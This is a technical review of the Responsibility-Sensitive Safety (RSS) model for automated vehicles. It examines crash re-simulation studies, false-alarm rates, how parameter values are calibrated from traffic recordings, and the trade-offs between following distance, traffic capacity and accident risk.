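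Hassanin and colleagues compared the controllers with the human drivers they had replaced in the critical events. They report that RSS made at least 80 per cent of the events less severe. For most events, the modified model predictive control raised the average minimum time to collision from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds, and the modified Intelligent Driver Model raised it from 1.53 to 3.44 seconds. *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios* (Hassanin, Wang and Wu, 2021), an earlier conference version, gives the same averages but reports that 88 per cent of events became less severe.

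These averages leave some events out. The human figure is 1.65 seconds in one comparison and 1.53 in the other, although the same people drove, so each average presumably covers a different majority of the 223 events. If severity fell in 80 per cent of the events, it did not fall in about 44. The averages do not cover those events, which could show where RSS fails.

The larger problem is that re-simulation tests the whole controller, not just RSS. A controller that takes over several seconds before the front car brakes can use that time to widen the gap and prevent the near-crash. This confirms that a greater following distance helps, but it doesn't show when the flag would have appeared to the human driver. The reported comparison is also with humans who had just come close to crashing, so almost any attentive controller would look good. Isolating the effect of RSS would require testing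 the same two controllers without it.

One of the authors, Xiangbin Wu, worked at Intel Labs China, and Intel owned Mobileye at the time. The test was therefore not fully independent, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

*Calibration and evaluation of responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) in automated vehicle performance* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), by an overlapping group of authors, used 200 cut-ins from the Shanghai recordings in which the time to collision fell below 3 seconds. The study used these events to calibrate the RSS parameters and to examine how an automated vehicle with RSS would perform.

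If events are selected for a low time to collision, RSS is certain to flag them, at least at motorway speeds. If a car cuts in at 80 km/h ahead of a follower travelling at 100 km/h, a time to collision below 3 seconds means a gap of less than 17 metres, while RSS with Reimann's values requires 66. With the follower at 100 km/h, every cut-in with a time to collision below 3 seconds breaks the distance rule, however slow the other car is. The 200 events can therefore show how well a controller recovers from a bad cut-in, but not how many bad cut-ins RSS would miss. They also can't be used to count false alarms, because they include no harmless cut-ins.

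### Real crashes

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* works out on paper whom RSS would hold responsible in the main types of crash. NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, had sorted the crashes in a 2004 database into 37 pre-crash scenarios, which cover 99.4 per cent of all crashes involving light vehicles. The paper considers only the scenarios that involve more than one road user, and leaves out vehicle failures, loss of control and collisions with stationary objects.

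Four of the scenarios are rear-end crashes, in which the car ahead accelerates, drives slowly, brakes or stands still. Mobileye treats them as one case and holds the rear driver responsible, as long as the front driver braked no harder than $b_{\max}$. After an unsafe cut-in, it blames the driver who changed lanes, but still expects the other driver to brake moderately. If a car creeps out of a side road while there is still enough room, Mobileye blames a driver with priority who fails to stop.

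The verdicts mostly match common sense, as the exercise was meant to show. But Mobileye, which developed the model, supplied both the verdicts and the views attributed to a reasonable person, with no outside judges. The exercise used no recorded trajectories, so it gives no lead times. A small arithmetical slip also suggests that nobody ran these cases through a program. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration and braking rates of 2 m/s², Mobileye gives a safe distance of roughly 15 metres, but the formula gives about 5.

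RSS does not guarantee a timely flag before every crash. In one example, a child runs into the road from behind a parked car, and the camera can first see the child when the two are only 0.3 metres apart along the road. No warning could help at that point. Mobileye judges the driver from the moment the child became visible. The driver is not responsible if he had been driving at a reasonable speed, did not accelerate, braked after the response time, and was on average slower than the child from then until the impact. Under RSS, such a crash counts as one the driver could not fairly have prevented, so the late flag is not a failure by the model's own standard.

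Recordings suitable for a real test do exist. The German In-Depth Accident Study documents injury crashes around Hannover and Dresden. It includes more than 2,500 details for each crash and reconstructions of the vehicles' paths. Many cases are available in a format that a simulator can load. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) found 925 usable cases for a test of automatic braking at junctions.

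*Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support* (2023) shows how one could test timing on such data. It applies three risk measures to two crashes, one between vehicles on the same path and one at a junction. It also creates a near-crash version of each, in which one vehicle brakes and lets the other pass. A good measure should rise early in the crash and stay lower in the near-crash. One measure did both. It was based on survival analysis, a statistical method for estimating the time until an event. RSS would have trouble meeting the second requirement because its yes-or-no flag would probably appear in both versions.

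*Assessing the crash avoidance potential of cut-in crashes* (Solin, 2025) re-simulated reconstructed crashes from Volvo Cars' accident database. The car that cut in followed its original path, while different driver models controlled the other car's brakes. An ideal driver model, which reacted earlier and braked harder than is really possible, avoided every frontal crash. Two reference driver models from a United Nations regulation avoided 38.5 and 81.8 per cent of them. Neither is RSS, but one, the Fuzzy Safety Model, decides how hard to brake using two fuzzy metrics like those that Lu and colleagues tested.

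Both models are supposed to represent a competent human, yet the share of crashes counted as "avoidable" is 38.5 per cent with one and 81.8 per cent with the other. The results of any future RSS test could also depend heavily on the choice of model. Solin knew of no earlier study that had run reference drivers on reconstructed crashes, although others had tried them on near-crashes.

No published study appears to replay plain RSS on recorded or reconstructed crashes and report when the danger threshold was reached. The closest work uses simulated crashes. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) uses a search program to find ways an automated car might hit a pedestrian, and labels each time step with its RSS classification. In one example, the lateral distance is too short from the start, and the longitudinal distance becomes too short only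 as the pedestrian nears the car, so the danger threshold time is easy to identify. Doing the same for a few hundred of the German crashes would require little more than choosing parameters and a rule for junctions.

### How many flags are false alarms

Even if such a replay found that RSS flags every crash in good time, the value of RSS as an alarm would depend on how rare danger is. In Elli's Los Angeles recordings, 0.15 per cent of cases were safety-critical. If a rule flagged all of these and, for illustration, 10 per cent of the rest, then in 100,000 cases it would flag 150 critical ones and 9,985 others. Only about 1.5 per cent of the flags, or one in 68, would mark critical cases.

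| Share of non-critical cases flagged | Flags per 100,000 cases | Share of flags that are critical |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,075 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 10,135 | 1.5% |
| 1% | about 1,150 | 13% |
| 0.15% | 300 | 50% |

Flagging fewer harmless cases changes the share of flagged cases that are critical much more than missing some critical cases does. If a rule catches only 120 of the 150 critical cases but flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, 11 per cent of the cases it flags are critical.

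Whether 1.5 per cent is bad depends on how the flag is used. As a description of how people follow, the flag can be right every time, because it does not predict that the front car will brake. But if a car braked hard at every flag, 67 out of 68 interventions would be in situations that did not turn critical. *Vision Zero* notes that strong braking without warning can itself be dangerous, and proposes a generalised form of RSS that intervenes earlier and more gently.

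Other proposals replace the yes-or-no flag with a graded measure. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* describes an extension that records how long a vehicle failed to resolve the dangerous situation. *Quantitative Risk Indices for Autonomous Vehicle Training Systems* estimates how likely an accident is once the safe distance is lost. Either measure could distinguish a driver who falls below the safe distance for a second from one who closes in on a braking car.

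The Fuzzy Safety Model reacts to a cut-in only if the other car is ahead, slower, moving sideways toward the model's own car and on course to overlap with it. This filter removes many harmless cases. If a car doing 105 km/h pulls in 25 metres ahead of one doing 100, for example, the model raises no alarm, while Reimann's values would flag it because they require 43 metres. But if the faster car brakes hard a second later, the model still raises no alarm until that car has become the slower one.

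## Which parameter values fit human driving, and how are they found?

The choice of parameter values largely determines whether flags come too late or too often. Researchers have taken values from the physical limits of cars, rules of thumb that drivers learn, recordings of ordinary car-following, and recordings of hard braking. The resulting safe distances at 100 km/h range from 8 to 166 metres.

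### What cars can do

Published figures for maximum braking differ, even though physical limits seem the most objective starting point. Althoff and Lösch put the maximum at about 8 m/s² on a good dry road. Intel writes in its RSS software documentation that modern cars can reach 12 m/s², which would require a friction coefficient of about 1.2. Using 12 m/s² instead of Intel's default of 8 for the front car would increase the safe distance for an automated car at 100 km/h from 104 to 120 metres.

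Acceleration is harder to set because it depends on speed. Intel gives a range of 3.4 to 7 m/s² for a standard car at low speeds and uses 3.5 as its default. At 100 km/h, a 1,500 kg car needs about 146 kW to accelerate at 3.5 m/s², ignoring air resistance, and many family cars have less power than that. A value that is realistic at a traffic light is therefore too high for the same car on a motorway. Intel recognises that acceleration varies with speed and type of vehicle, but it uses one constant because the software cannot determine what every nearby car is capable of.

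Setting every parameter to its extreme value makes the rule unusable. An acceleration of 7 m/s² and front-car braking of 12 m/s² would raise Intel's safe following distance from 104 metres to 150. Intel warns that a large difference between the braking rates assumed for the front and rear cars makes a car too defensive to take part in dense traffic.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) examines what guaranteeing safety would require and identifies the wide range of driving conditions as a particular problem. It also warns that the surroundings can make a situation unsafe even when every vehicle has obeyed RSS. Suppose a driver at 100 km/h keeps exactly the 48 metres that Reimann's values require, then reaches a slippery stretch that halves his braking to 3 m/s². If the car ahead is already back on dry road and can still brake at 8 m/s², he now needs 127 metres.

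A car's physical limits are also a poor guide to what drivers do willingly. *Operational Safety Assessment Methodology Framework* (Como, 2022), a dissertation on scoring the safety of automated vehicles, gives example thresholds for aggressive driving. Converted from multiples of gravity, they are about 4.2 m/s² for speeding up and 6.0 m/s² for braking. Braking as hard as Reimann's parameter set demands is aggressive by that standard, while Intel's 4 m/s² is below the threshold.

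### Rules of thumb and Intel's defaults

Intel took its braking rates from German driving schools, which teach 4 m/s² for the weaker value and 8 m/s² for the stronger. It considers two seconds a common-sense response time for people and assumes one second for the automated car running the software. The software treats every other vehicle as human-driven because it cannot distinguish automated vehicles from human-driven ones.

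At 100 km/h, these defaults require a following distance of 104 metres with a response time of one second and 166 metres with two. A replay of human traffic would have to use the longer distance, which is a time gap of 6 seconds. Intel calls its values a conservative starting point. It compares them with the German half-speedometer rule, which gives a distance of only 25 metres at 50 km/h, and concludes that its values may need adjusting.

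Much of the excess comes from assuming that the rear car accelerates during the response time. In Intel's example of a car at 50 km/h with a two-second response time, assuming an acceleration of about 4 m/s² doubles the distance from 40 metres to about 80. Intel suggests that the formula assume acceleration only up to the speed limit. The assumed acceleration is then zero for a car already at the limit. With a one-second response time, this reduces the safe distance at 50 km/h from 41 metres to 26, almost exactly the half-speedometer distance.

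The match doesn't hold at higher speeds. At 100 km/h, the same calculation gives 76 metres, while the half-speedometer rule gives 50 metres. The RSS distance would grow in proportion to speed, as the distance under the rule does, only if both cars braked at the same rate. In that case, the rule corresponds to a response time of 1.8 seconds with no acceleration.

Another possible remedy is to require room for acceleration only when the rear car is meant to accelerate. Intel decided against this for its software because the car might speed up unintentionally, for instance on a slope, and because the distance would apply whatever the driver intended if regulators adopted the formula. Hassanin and colleagues came close to the opposite choice when they dropped the assumed maximum acceleration from their formula.

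Intel derived its limits for sideways acceleration and braking from the width of a lane. Two cars 2 metres wide, each in the middle of a lane 3 metres wide, are each half a metre from the line between them. Each must be able to accelerate sideways for two seconds and then brake that movement to a stop without crossing the line. If the acceleration and braking rates were equal, both would have to stay at roughly 0.1 m/s², and a lane change would take almost 8 seconds. Intel therefore chose 0.2 m/s² for accelerating and 0.8 m/s² for braking, which moves each car exactly half a metre.

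These values leave no room for the margin μ, which Intel sets at 10 cm. Two human drivers in such lanes would need 1.1 metres between their cars and have only 1.0. The limit of 0.2 m/s² also hardly reflects how people drive, since even a smooth lane change reaches about 1.1 m/s². Here Intel fitted the parameters to the road so that cars could pass each other, without considering how people drive.

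IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard for the safety models of automated vehicles, lists the kinds of behaviour by other road users about which a model must include reasonably foreseeable assumptions, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. It does not set values for these assumptions, so it gives no basis for choosing between Reimann's 48 metres and Intel's 104.

### Fitting the formula to Los Angeles traffic

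In *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, Huang, Elli and colleagues (2021) used recorded traffic to choose all four longitudinal values. They wanted a method that did not need many crashes or critical events. Elli presented the method in her slides and applied it to the Los Angeles drone recordings of over 30,000 vehicles.

The researchers first extracted cases of one vehicle following another. They classed the 0.15 per cent of cases with braking of at least 4 m/s² as safety-critical and the rest as safe. If each case were a separate vehicle, about 45 of the 30,000 vehicles would be critical.

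They then searched for the parameter set that minimises

$$\sum_i \sum_t \left|\,d_i(t) - d_i^{\mathrm{RSS}}(t)\,\right|$$

Here $d_i(t)$ is the gap that vehicle i leaves at time t, and $d_i^{\mathrm{RSS}}(t)$ is the safe longitudinal distance for the speeds at that moment. The sum adds up the absolute difference between the two, in metres, over all frames and vehicles. A gap 10 metres shorter than the safe distance therefore counts the same as one 10 metres longer.

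A genetic algorithm searched for the parameter values. This kind of algorithm starts with many candidate sets within given bounds, scores each one, and builds the next generation by mixing and slightly altering the best. It suits this problem because the RSS formula is nonlinear in its parameters and the solution must also meet constraints.

The side conditions are where the critical events come in. The researchers fitted the formula once to the safe events and once to the critical ones, and checked each fit against the other group:

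- The distance fitted to safe events must be at least as long as the gaps in critical events, so that those events count as too close.
- The distance fitted to critical events must be no longer than the gaps in safe events, so that those events do not.

As printed, the conditions compare distances at the same time t in different events, even though the events don't share a clock or a speed. The conditions make most sense if the program applies the fitted parameters to the speeds in the event it is checking.

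The fit to safe events gave a response time of 1.92 seconds, close to Intel's two seconds. But this figure comes from the gaps between cars, and nobody measured how quickly these drivers reacted.

The threshold for a critical event is also a poor match for RSS. With Intel's default of 4 m/s² for $b_{\min}$, every driver who makes the proper response brakes hard enough for the researchers to class the event as safety-critical, but they class it as safe if the driver ignores a short gap and nothing happens.

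### Why the fit lands in the middle

The distance that minimizes the sum of absolute differences from a set of gaps is their median. Suppose nine cars follow others at the same speed with gaps of 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 45, 55, 70 and 90 metres. The best-fitting distance is 35 metres. Raising it to 36 would bring it a metre closer to four of the gaps but a metre further from the other five, and lowering it to 34 would also bring it closer to four and further from five. So although all nine drivers are classed as safe, four of them follow at less than the fitted distance.

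RSS has to fit many speeds at once, which changes the balance only slightly. At the best response time, the frames in which drivers are too close must balance those in which they are further back than required, with each frame weighted by

$$(v_r + \rho a)\left(1 + \frac{a}{b_{\min}}\right)$$

The weight grows with speed, so frames recorded at higher speeds count for more. The result is otherwise the same, and about half of safe driving is at less than the fitted distance, unless a bound or a side condition stops the search first.

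The side condition on this fit requires the distance to cover the drivers in critical events. If some of them had gaps longer than the fitted distance, the program must lengthen the distance, which also leaves more of the safe frames with gaps shorter than it.

The value of 1.92 seconds is at least consistent with a fit to the middle of the range of human driving. If the fitted braking rates were equal and the acceleration zero, the safe distance would be a time gap of 1.92 seconds. In SHRP 2, on roads with a 65 mph limit, young drivers followed more closely than that for about 61 per cent of the miles with a measured gap, and older drivers for about 44 per cent. These shares are only a rough check, because unequal braking rates or a positive acceleration would change them.

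The fit to critical events errs in the other direction, making the distance too short. Without its side condition, it would leave about half of the critical frames outside the fitted distance. The side condition then shortens the distance further until it excludes the gaps of safe drivers, so a single driver calmly tailgating at 8 metres would reduce it to 8 metres at his speed. One parameter set could satisfy both conditions only if every critical gap were shorter than every safe gap at comparable speeds. That is very unlikely, because uneventful tailgating is so common on ordinary roads.

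Como repeats a list of criteria for a good safety metric, which includes few false alarms and few missed events. The Los Angeles objective measures distance in metres and counts neither. That is sensible for describing typical following, and a few drivers who are 300 metres behind barely affect the median. But a threshold that flags half of all safe cases would be nearly useless as an alarm.

A small change to the objective would produce a threshold that most drivers respect. If the objective penalised gaps that are too short 19 times as heavily per metre as gaps that are too long, the best distance in the single-speed example would be the one that 5 per cent of drivers fall short of. Someone would still have to choose the factor of 19, but the choice would be explicit. Elli describes the method as a way for governments to set a desired level of risk from real data, and this penalty would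 let them specify that level directly.

### From 1.92 seconds to 0.5

Elli applied the values from the safe events to the complete set of recordings. She also replaced the response time of 1.92 seconds with 0.5 seconds, the value she assumed for an automated vehicle.

At 100 km/h, this substitution shortens the safe distance by at least 39 metres, unless the shorter distance reaches zero, because the rear car travels that much less at its present speed before it brakes. The reduction is larger if the rear car is assumed to accelerate before braking. With Intel's defaults for the other parameters, the safe distance falls from 160 metres to 75.

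A shorter response time, such as 0.5 seconds, is reasonable for an automated vehicle. Fewer human drivers will then count as too close, as in the replay by Althoff and Lösch. But the side condition guaranteed that the safe distance was at least as long as the gaps in critical events only with the fitted response time of 1.92 seconds. With 0.5 seconds, a driver who was 39 metres back in a critical event may no longer count as too close. To restore the condition, the fit would have to run again with the response time fixed at 0.5 seconds.

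With the substitution, only the acceleration and braking rates behind the threshold come from the Los Angeles drivers, while the response time is assumed. If the fitted distance lies in the middle of human gaps, an alarm based on the shorter distance flags less often because of that assumed response time.

### Calibration with other recordings

Xu, Wang and colleagues also used the Shanghai recordings to calibrate RSS for one car following another, in *Calibration and evaluation of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model of autonomous car-following maneuvers*, and Liu and colleagues did the same for cut-ins. Four of the five researchers on the car-following study later co-wrote the evaluation by Hassanin and colleagues, which changes the formula itself. Changing the parameter values can have some of the same effect as changing the formula. For example, dropping the assumed acceleration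 shortens Intel's safe distance from 104 metres to 76, and so would keeping the formula and raising $b_{\min}$ from 4 to about 5.2 m/s².

*SafeCast* (2025), a model that predicts how surrounding traffic will move, sets the response time on highways at 0.8 seconds but infers the limits on acceleration and braking from the past movements of the road users in each scene. This is meant to reflect differences in traffic density and willingness to take risks, and to make RSS less conservative.

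Drivers' limits are hard to estimate from recordings because people rarely reach them. Suppose a program took each car's hardest recorded braking as its maximum, and the follower had never braked harder than 1 m/s² while the car ahead had reached 3 m/s². With a response time of 0.8 seconds and an acceleration of 1 m/s², the safe distance at 100 km/h would be 302 metres. If the two cars swapped places, it would be zero. Both results reflect how hard the cars happened to brake in the recording, not how hard they could brake. Measurement noise makes such maxima even less reliable.

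Parameter values fitted to one set of recordings may also not fit driving elsewhere. Como warns that driving can differ drastically between regions even when the operating conditions are similar. Elli lists other recordings, and situations other than car-following, as future work. *Validation and Analysis of Driving Safety Assessment Metrics in Real-world Car-Following Scenarios* has since used drone recordings of 12 scenes around Phoenix to study how the choice of parameters and thresholds affects several safety metrics.

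Much of the American work has connections to the companies behind RSS. The Institute of Automated Mobility's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* project in Arizona aims to set parameter values from American recordings. Its listed experts, Maria Elli and Yan Chen, both worked on the Los Angeles study. Mobileye is a member of the institute. An independent team could repeat the fit, since the objective and the side conditions are public.

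Como also mentions basing the safe distance on dangerous events instead of driving habits. Researchers would first define a near-miss, then set the distance to identify such events, which would make the threshold's purpose explicit.

### The parameter sets compared

The distances below apply when both cars travel at the same speed.

| Source of the values | ρ (s) | a (m/s²) | $b_{\min}$ (m/s²) | $b_{\max}$ (m/s²) | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 100 km/h |
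|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Althoff and Lösch, automated car | 0.3 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 m | 8 m |
| Maierhofer and colleagues | 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 10.5 | 5 m | 10 m |
| Reimann and colleagues | 0.6 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 21 m | 48 m |
| German half-speedometer rule | – | – | – | – | 25 m | 50 m |
| Ahn and Kim | 1 | 4 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 29 m | 54 m |
| Althoff and Lösch, human driver | 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 28 m | 56 m |
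| Set quoted by Hasuo | 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 18 m | 61 m |
| Hekmatnejad and colleagues | 0.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 10 | 33 m | 92 m |
| Intel, automated car | 1 | 3.5 | 4 | 8 | 41 m | 104 m |
| Intel, human driver | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 8 | 77 m | 166 m |

The values that Hekmatnejad and colleagues tried in their sensitivity test would stretch the range further, but some of them are physically implausible.

Which parameter set requires the longer distance depends on speed. The set that Hasuo quotes requires 10 metres less than Althoff and Lösch's human values at 50 km/h, but 5 metres more at 100 km/h. Fitting the parameters to city traffic could therefore favour one set and fitting them to motorway traffic another, even if the same people drove in both.

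Four of these rows give distances between 48 and 56 metres at 100 km/h, or 1.7 to 2 seconds, near the middle of the gaps in the SHRP 2 example. The two shortest distances are below half a second, and drivers in that example rarely got so close. None of the sets gives a distance between 10 and 48 metres. A one-second threshold (about 28 metres) would fall in that range and flag a minority of those drivers' miles, instead of about half as at 48 to 56 metres.

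### Why following data cannot separate the values

If Althoff and Lösch had given both cars a braking rate of 3 m/s² instead of 8, their safe distance for human drivers at a steady 100 km/h would still be 56 metres, so recordings of steady following can't show which value is right.

The same problem affects the full formula. When both cars travel at speed v, it becomes

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 k + \rho k\,v + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{b_{\min}} - \frac{1}{b_{\max}}\right)v^2, \qquad k = 1 + \frac{a}{b_{\min}}$$

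When both cars travel at the same speed, the RSS safe distance is a constant plus a multiple of the speed plus a multiple of its square. Even perfect data on steady following can determine only these three coefficients, but the formula has four parameters. One parameter can therefore vary over some range without changing the fit, as long as the other three change with it.

Intel's values for an automated car are a response time of 1 second and rates of 3.5, 4 and 8 m/s². A response time of 0.8 seconds with rates of 4.38, 3.26 and 5.49 m/s² gives the same safe distance at every speed, apart from rounding, even though it describes a quicker response and weaker brakes. A genetic algorithm could return either set, depending on its bounds and random start, and both would score equally well.

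In principle, a fit can distinguish the two sets when the cars travel at different speeds, because the front car's speed affects only its own stopping distance. If the follower is driving at 100 km/h and the front car at 90, Intel's set requires a gap of 113 metres and the alternative requires 117. But cars that follow each other steadily have nearly the same speed, and with a difference of 2 km/h the required gaps differ by less than a metre. The gaps that drivers leave on the same road vary by tens of metres, so the fit would need a great deal of data with large speed differences to distinguish the sets.

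The ambiguity is larger when real data cover only a narrow range of speeds or when a fit is approximate. Reimann's values, with a response time of 0.6 seconds and unequal braking rates, give gaps within about 4 metres of the half-speedometer rule from 50 to 130 km/h. A response time of 1.8 seconds with equal braking rates and no acceleration reproduces the rule exactly. Both sets of values could easily fit recorded gaps scattered around the rule, although one response time is three times the other.

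Drivers also don't calculate stopping distances. A driver who leaves a one-second gap at 100 km/h could be alert enough to respond within a second and expect to brake as hard as the car ahead. He could equally need 1.5 seconds to respond and expect to brake at 8 m/s² while the car ahead manages only 6.2 m/s². Or he may never have thought about it. The program's estimate of the front car's braking may therefore reflect the following driver's optimism.

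The ambiguity matters when someone changes one value and keeps the rest, as Elli did with the response time. At 100 km/h, Ahn and Kim's set and Althoff and Lösch's human set require following distances of 54 and 56 metres, so car-following data at that speed would hardly distinguish them. If the response time is changed to 0.5 seconds in both sets, the distances become 26 and 14 metres.

Measurements from outside the traffic recording can reduce the number of parameters to fit. Tests of how long drivers take to brake give a response time, and tyre tests give an upper limit on the front car's braking. Recordings of emergencies in instrumented cars can show when each driver started braking and how hard. Fixing the response time and the front car's braking from these measurements leaves only the acceleration and the rear car's braking to estimate from car-following data.

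## Do frequent violations mean that the rule is too strict or that people drive too close?

If half the drivers on a motorway keep less than the RSS distance, the formula may require more room than careful people need, or those drivers may be taking a risk that seldom leads to an accident. Replaying recorded driving gives the same percentage of violations in both cases. Deciding between them requires knowing the effect of short gaps on accidents and of long gaps on traffic, and replays measure neither.

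### What long gaps cost

Most short gaps end harmlessly, which is the simplest reason to suspect that the rule is too strict. UDV, the accident research department of the German insurers' association, worked with Dresden University of Technology to film motorway traffic by drone for three hours per site. According to UDV's *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* (2024), they measured about 140,000 gaps on three-lane sections, and roughly 38 per cent, or some 53,000, were shorter than two seconds. In all of 2022, the authorities recorded 6,971 driving errors of the type "insufficient safety distance" on all German motorways.

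The rarity of crashes after violations is only weak evidence that the rule is too strict. The length of a gap matters only when the car ahead brakes hard, which doesn't happen on most trips. We would therefore expect tens of thousands of gaps to pass without a crash whether or not they were long enough.

Traffic flow provides a firmer argument. Mattas, Makridis and colleagues simulated a freeway in 2019 to compare RSS with human drivers under various parameter values, but simple division gives a rough estimate of a lane's capacity. At 100 km/h, a column of traffic 100 kilometres long passes a given point in an hour. Dividing that length by the space each car takes up (the gap plus 4.5 metres for the car) gives the most cars one lane can carry in an hour.

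| Following distance at 100 km/h | Gap | Cars per lane per hour, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One-second gap | 28 m | 3,100 |
| Reimann's values without acceleration | 33 m | 2,700 |
| Reimann's values | 48 m | 1,900 |
| German half-speedometer rule | 50 m | 1,800 |
| Hekmatnejad's values | 92 m | 1,000 |
| Intel, automated car | 104 m | 900 |
| Intel, human driver | 166 m | 600 |

Slowing down would help only a little. With Intel's values for an automated car, a lane carries the most traffic at about 40 km/h, and even then only 1,100 cars an hour.

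These limits apply to a full lane in which every car keeps exactly the minimum distance. At night, when traffic is light, long gaps don't reduce flow. In heavy traffic, they may recover some of the lost capacity, because a driver with room can ease off where a tailgater has to brake, and because long gaps can prevent accidents that block lanes.

Other drivers also move into long gaps. When drivers in the UDV recordings moved from the right lane to the middle one, 30 per cent of the gaps they used were under 100 metres, so many people would take the 104-metre gap that Intel's values create. If one of them moves into the middle of it, the driver behind has about 50 metres left and must fall back another 54. Doing this once a minute lowers his average speed by only about 3 km/h. But the drivers behind him also have to slow down, and he spends part of the trip too close to the car ahead because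 others have moved in front of him.

A rule that triggers later recovers much of the traffic flow, but it also gives a later warning. Dropping the assumed acceleration, much as Hassanin and colleagues did, raises the traffic limit with Reimann's values from 1,900 cars to 2,700.

### What short gaps cost

Accident records support the view that people drive too close. Insufficient distance made up 20 per cent of recorded driving errors on German motorways in 2010 and 30 per cent in 2022, and over that period it replaced inappropriate speed as the main cause of accidents. Between 2017 and 2019, UDV counted insufficient distance as a cause in 23,878 of 61,445 injury accidents, or 39 per cent. These accidents happen mainly in the morning and afternoon peaks, and the share of cars driving less than two seconds behind the vehicle ahead rises steadily as the road fills up.

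Rear-end collisions are frequent in the left lane, where short gaps are most common. On two-lane sections, more than 60 per cent of left-lane gaps were under two seconds, compared with 23 per cent in the right lane.

But UDV also compared ten accident black spots with ten control points. If short gaps determined where accidents happen, they should be more common at the black spots. In the left lane of three-lane roads, however, 43 per cent of gaps were under two seconds at the black spots and 52 per cent at the control points. In the right lane, the figure was 26 per cent at both. Perhaps short gaps are so common everywhere that something else, such as a queue that forms every afternoon, determines where they lead to crashes. Three hours of filming per site may also have missed the dangerous periods.

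At most 4 per cent of the gaps that trucks left were under one second, yet truck drivers were mainly to blame in more than half of the fatal accidents that involved insufficient distance. Trucks don't necessarily crash more often, since their weight makes a collision worse at any gap, but these figures show that gap length alone is a poor guide to deaths.

The accident label may also be misleading. UDV read 300 descriptions of injury accidents. About a third mentioned a traffic jam, another 12 per cent mentioned a collision with stationary traffic but no jam, and only 4 per cent mentioned emergency braking. A driver who runs into the end of a queue has failed to keep his distance by the time of impact, but he may not have been following anyone closely beforehand. Olleja (2026), in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, found a similar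 pattern in reconstructed German rear-end crashes. In more than half of them, the car in front was not braking, and the driver behind had approached a slower or stationary car and reacted too late.

RSS would flag such a driver only shortly before impact. With Reimann's values, a car approaching a stationary queue at 100 km/h becomes too close at 97 metres, which is 3.5 seconds before it hits the queue. A habit of leaving long gaps would not have helped this driver, because he was not following another car. The 39 per cent is therefore not the share of injury accidents that longer following distances would prevent.

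The best evidence that people misjudge short gaps comes from where they look. Olleja reports that drivers who follow at shorter time gaps hardly change how they look away from the road, despite the higher crash risk. They do adjust when they are closing in on the car ahead, and seldom begin to look away once the time to collision falls below roughly 3 to 5 seconds. So they seem to treat closing in as dangerous but a steady short gap as harmless. At a one-second gap and with equally good brakes, a driver who looks away for a second and a half just as the car ahead brakes hard can no longer stop in time when he looks back. The drivers in this study were employees hired to collect data, so they may not represent everyone, but ordinary drivers are probably not much more careful.

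### Human and machine drivers need different numbers

Some of the disagreement comes from applying a rule for machines to people. If a replay assumes a response time of 0.5 seconds, a driver who satisfies the rule may still be unsafe, because people usually react more slowly than that. A replay that assumes two seconds is little help in judging whether a self-driving car with faster reactions would hold up traffic.

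Weast goes further and treats the parameters as a matter of culture. He calls keeping a safe distance an implicit rule of driving, and writes that it may mean one thing in Germany and something entirely different in Italy. He therefore argues that regulators should tune the values to what people expect where the car drives. He also admits that the manoeuvres needed to squeeze into traffic are often provably unsafe, although people perform them all the time, usually without harm. If he is right, a high violation rate may simply mean that someone has chosen the wrong values for the region.

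If drivers in a region usually follow at 0.8 seconds, tuning the rule to their expectations makes tailgating compliant. A society can decide to accept more risk in exchange for more traffic, but to do so knowingly it needs an estimate of how many injuries the shorter distance would cause, and local custom doesn't provide that estimate.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua claim that RSS can prevent crashes without reducing throughput. In *Vision Zero*, they propose a system for human-driven cars that brakes early and gently instead of hard at the last moment. They contrast this with measures such as lowering a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h, which lengthens every trip by two-thirds. Their system would intervene only when a driver is not being careful, and would brake so mildly that most drivers would not mind.

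Gentle braking takes up more road, however. In their version, the braking builds up at a steady rate j until it reaches $b_{\min}$. Compared with full braking from the start, this lengthens the stopping distance by

$$\frac{vT}{2} - \frac{b_{\min}T^2}{24}, \qquad T = \frac{b_{\min}}{j}$$

where T is the time the braking takes to build up. Suppose a car at 100 km/h takes two seconds to reach 4 m/s², and the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s². The gradual build-up adds 27 metres, and the safe distance rises from 48 metres to 75, even with no response time. A full lane could then carry about 1,250 cars an hour. If 38 per cent of drivers follow at under two seconds, as in the UDV recordings, the system would have to keep braking until much longer gaps had opened up. The claim about throughput is plausible on a half-empty road, or with parameters that keep the distance short. It can't hold for every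 parameter set on a full one.

### When the safe distance is too short

A driver can also keep the RSS distance and still not have enough room. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast examine what happens when actual braking rates differ from the assumed ones. The follower's brakes may be wet, worn or overheated. On a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car and have less left to slow it. The car ahead may have better tyres than its maker fitted. On the same stretch of snowy road, the leader's wheels can run on a cleared track while the follower's, slightly to one side, are on ice.

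Some of these effects are small. On a 5 per cent downhill slope, gravity takes about 0.5 m/s² from both cars' braking, which raises the safe distance with Reimann's values from 48 metres to 52. Large differences in grip between the cars matter far more. Koopman and his co-authors calculated distances for two cars at 90 km/h with a response time of half a second:

| Follower's braking | Front car's braking | Safe distance |
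|---|---|---|
| 1 g or more | Up to 0.3 g | 1.4 m |
| At least 0.6 g | Up to 1 g | 40.5 m |
| At least 0.3 g | Up to 1 g | 100.1 m |
| At least 0.05 g (ice) | Up to 1 g | 695.3 m |
| At least 0.05 g (ice) | No limit | 727.2 m |

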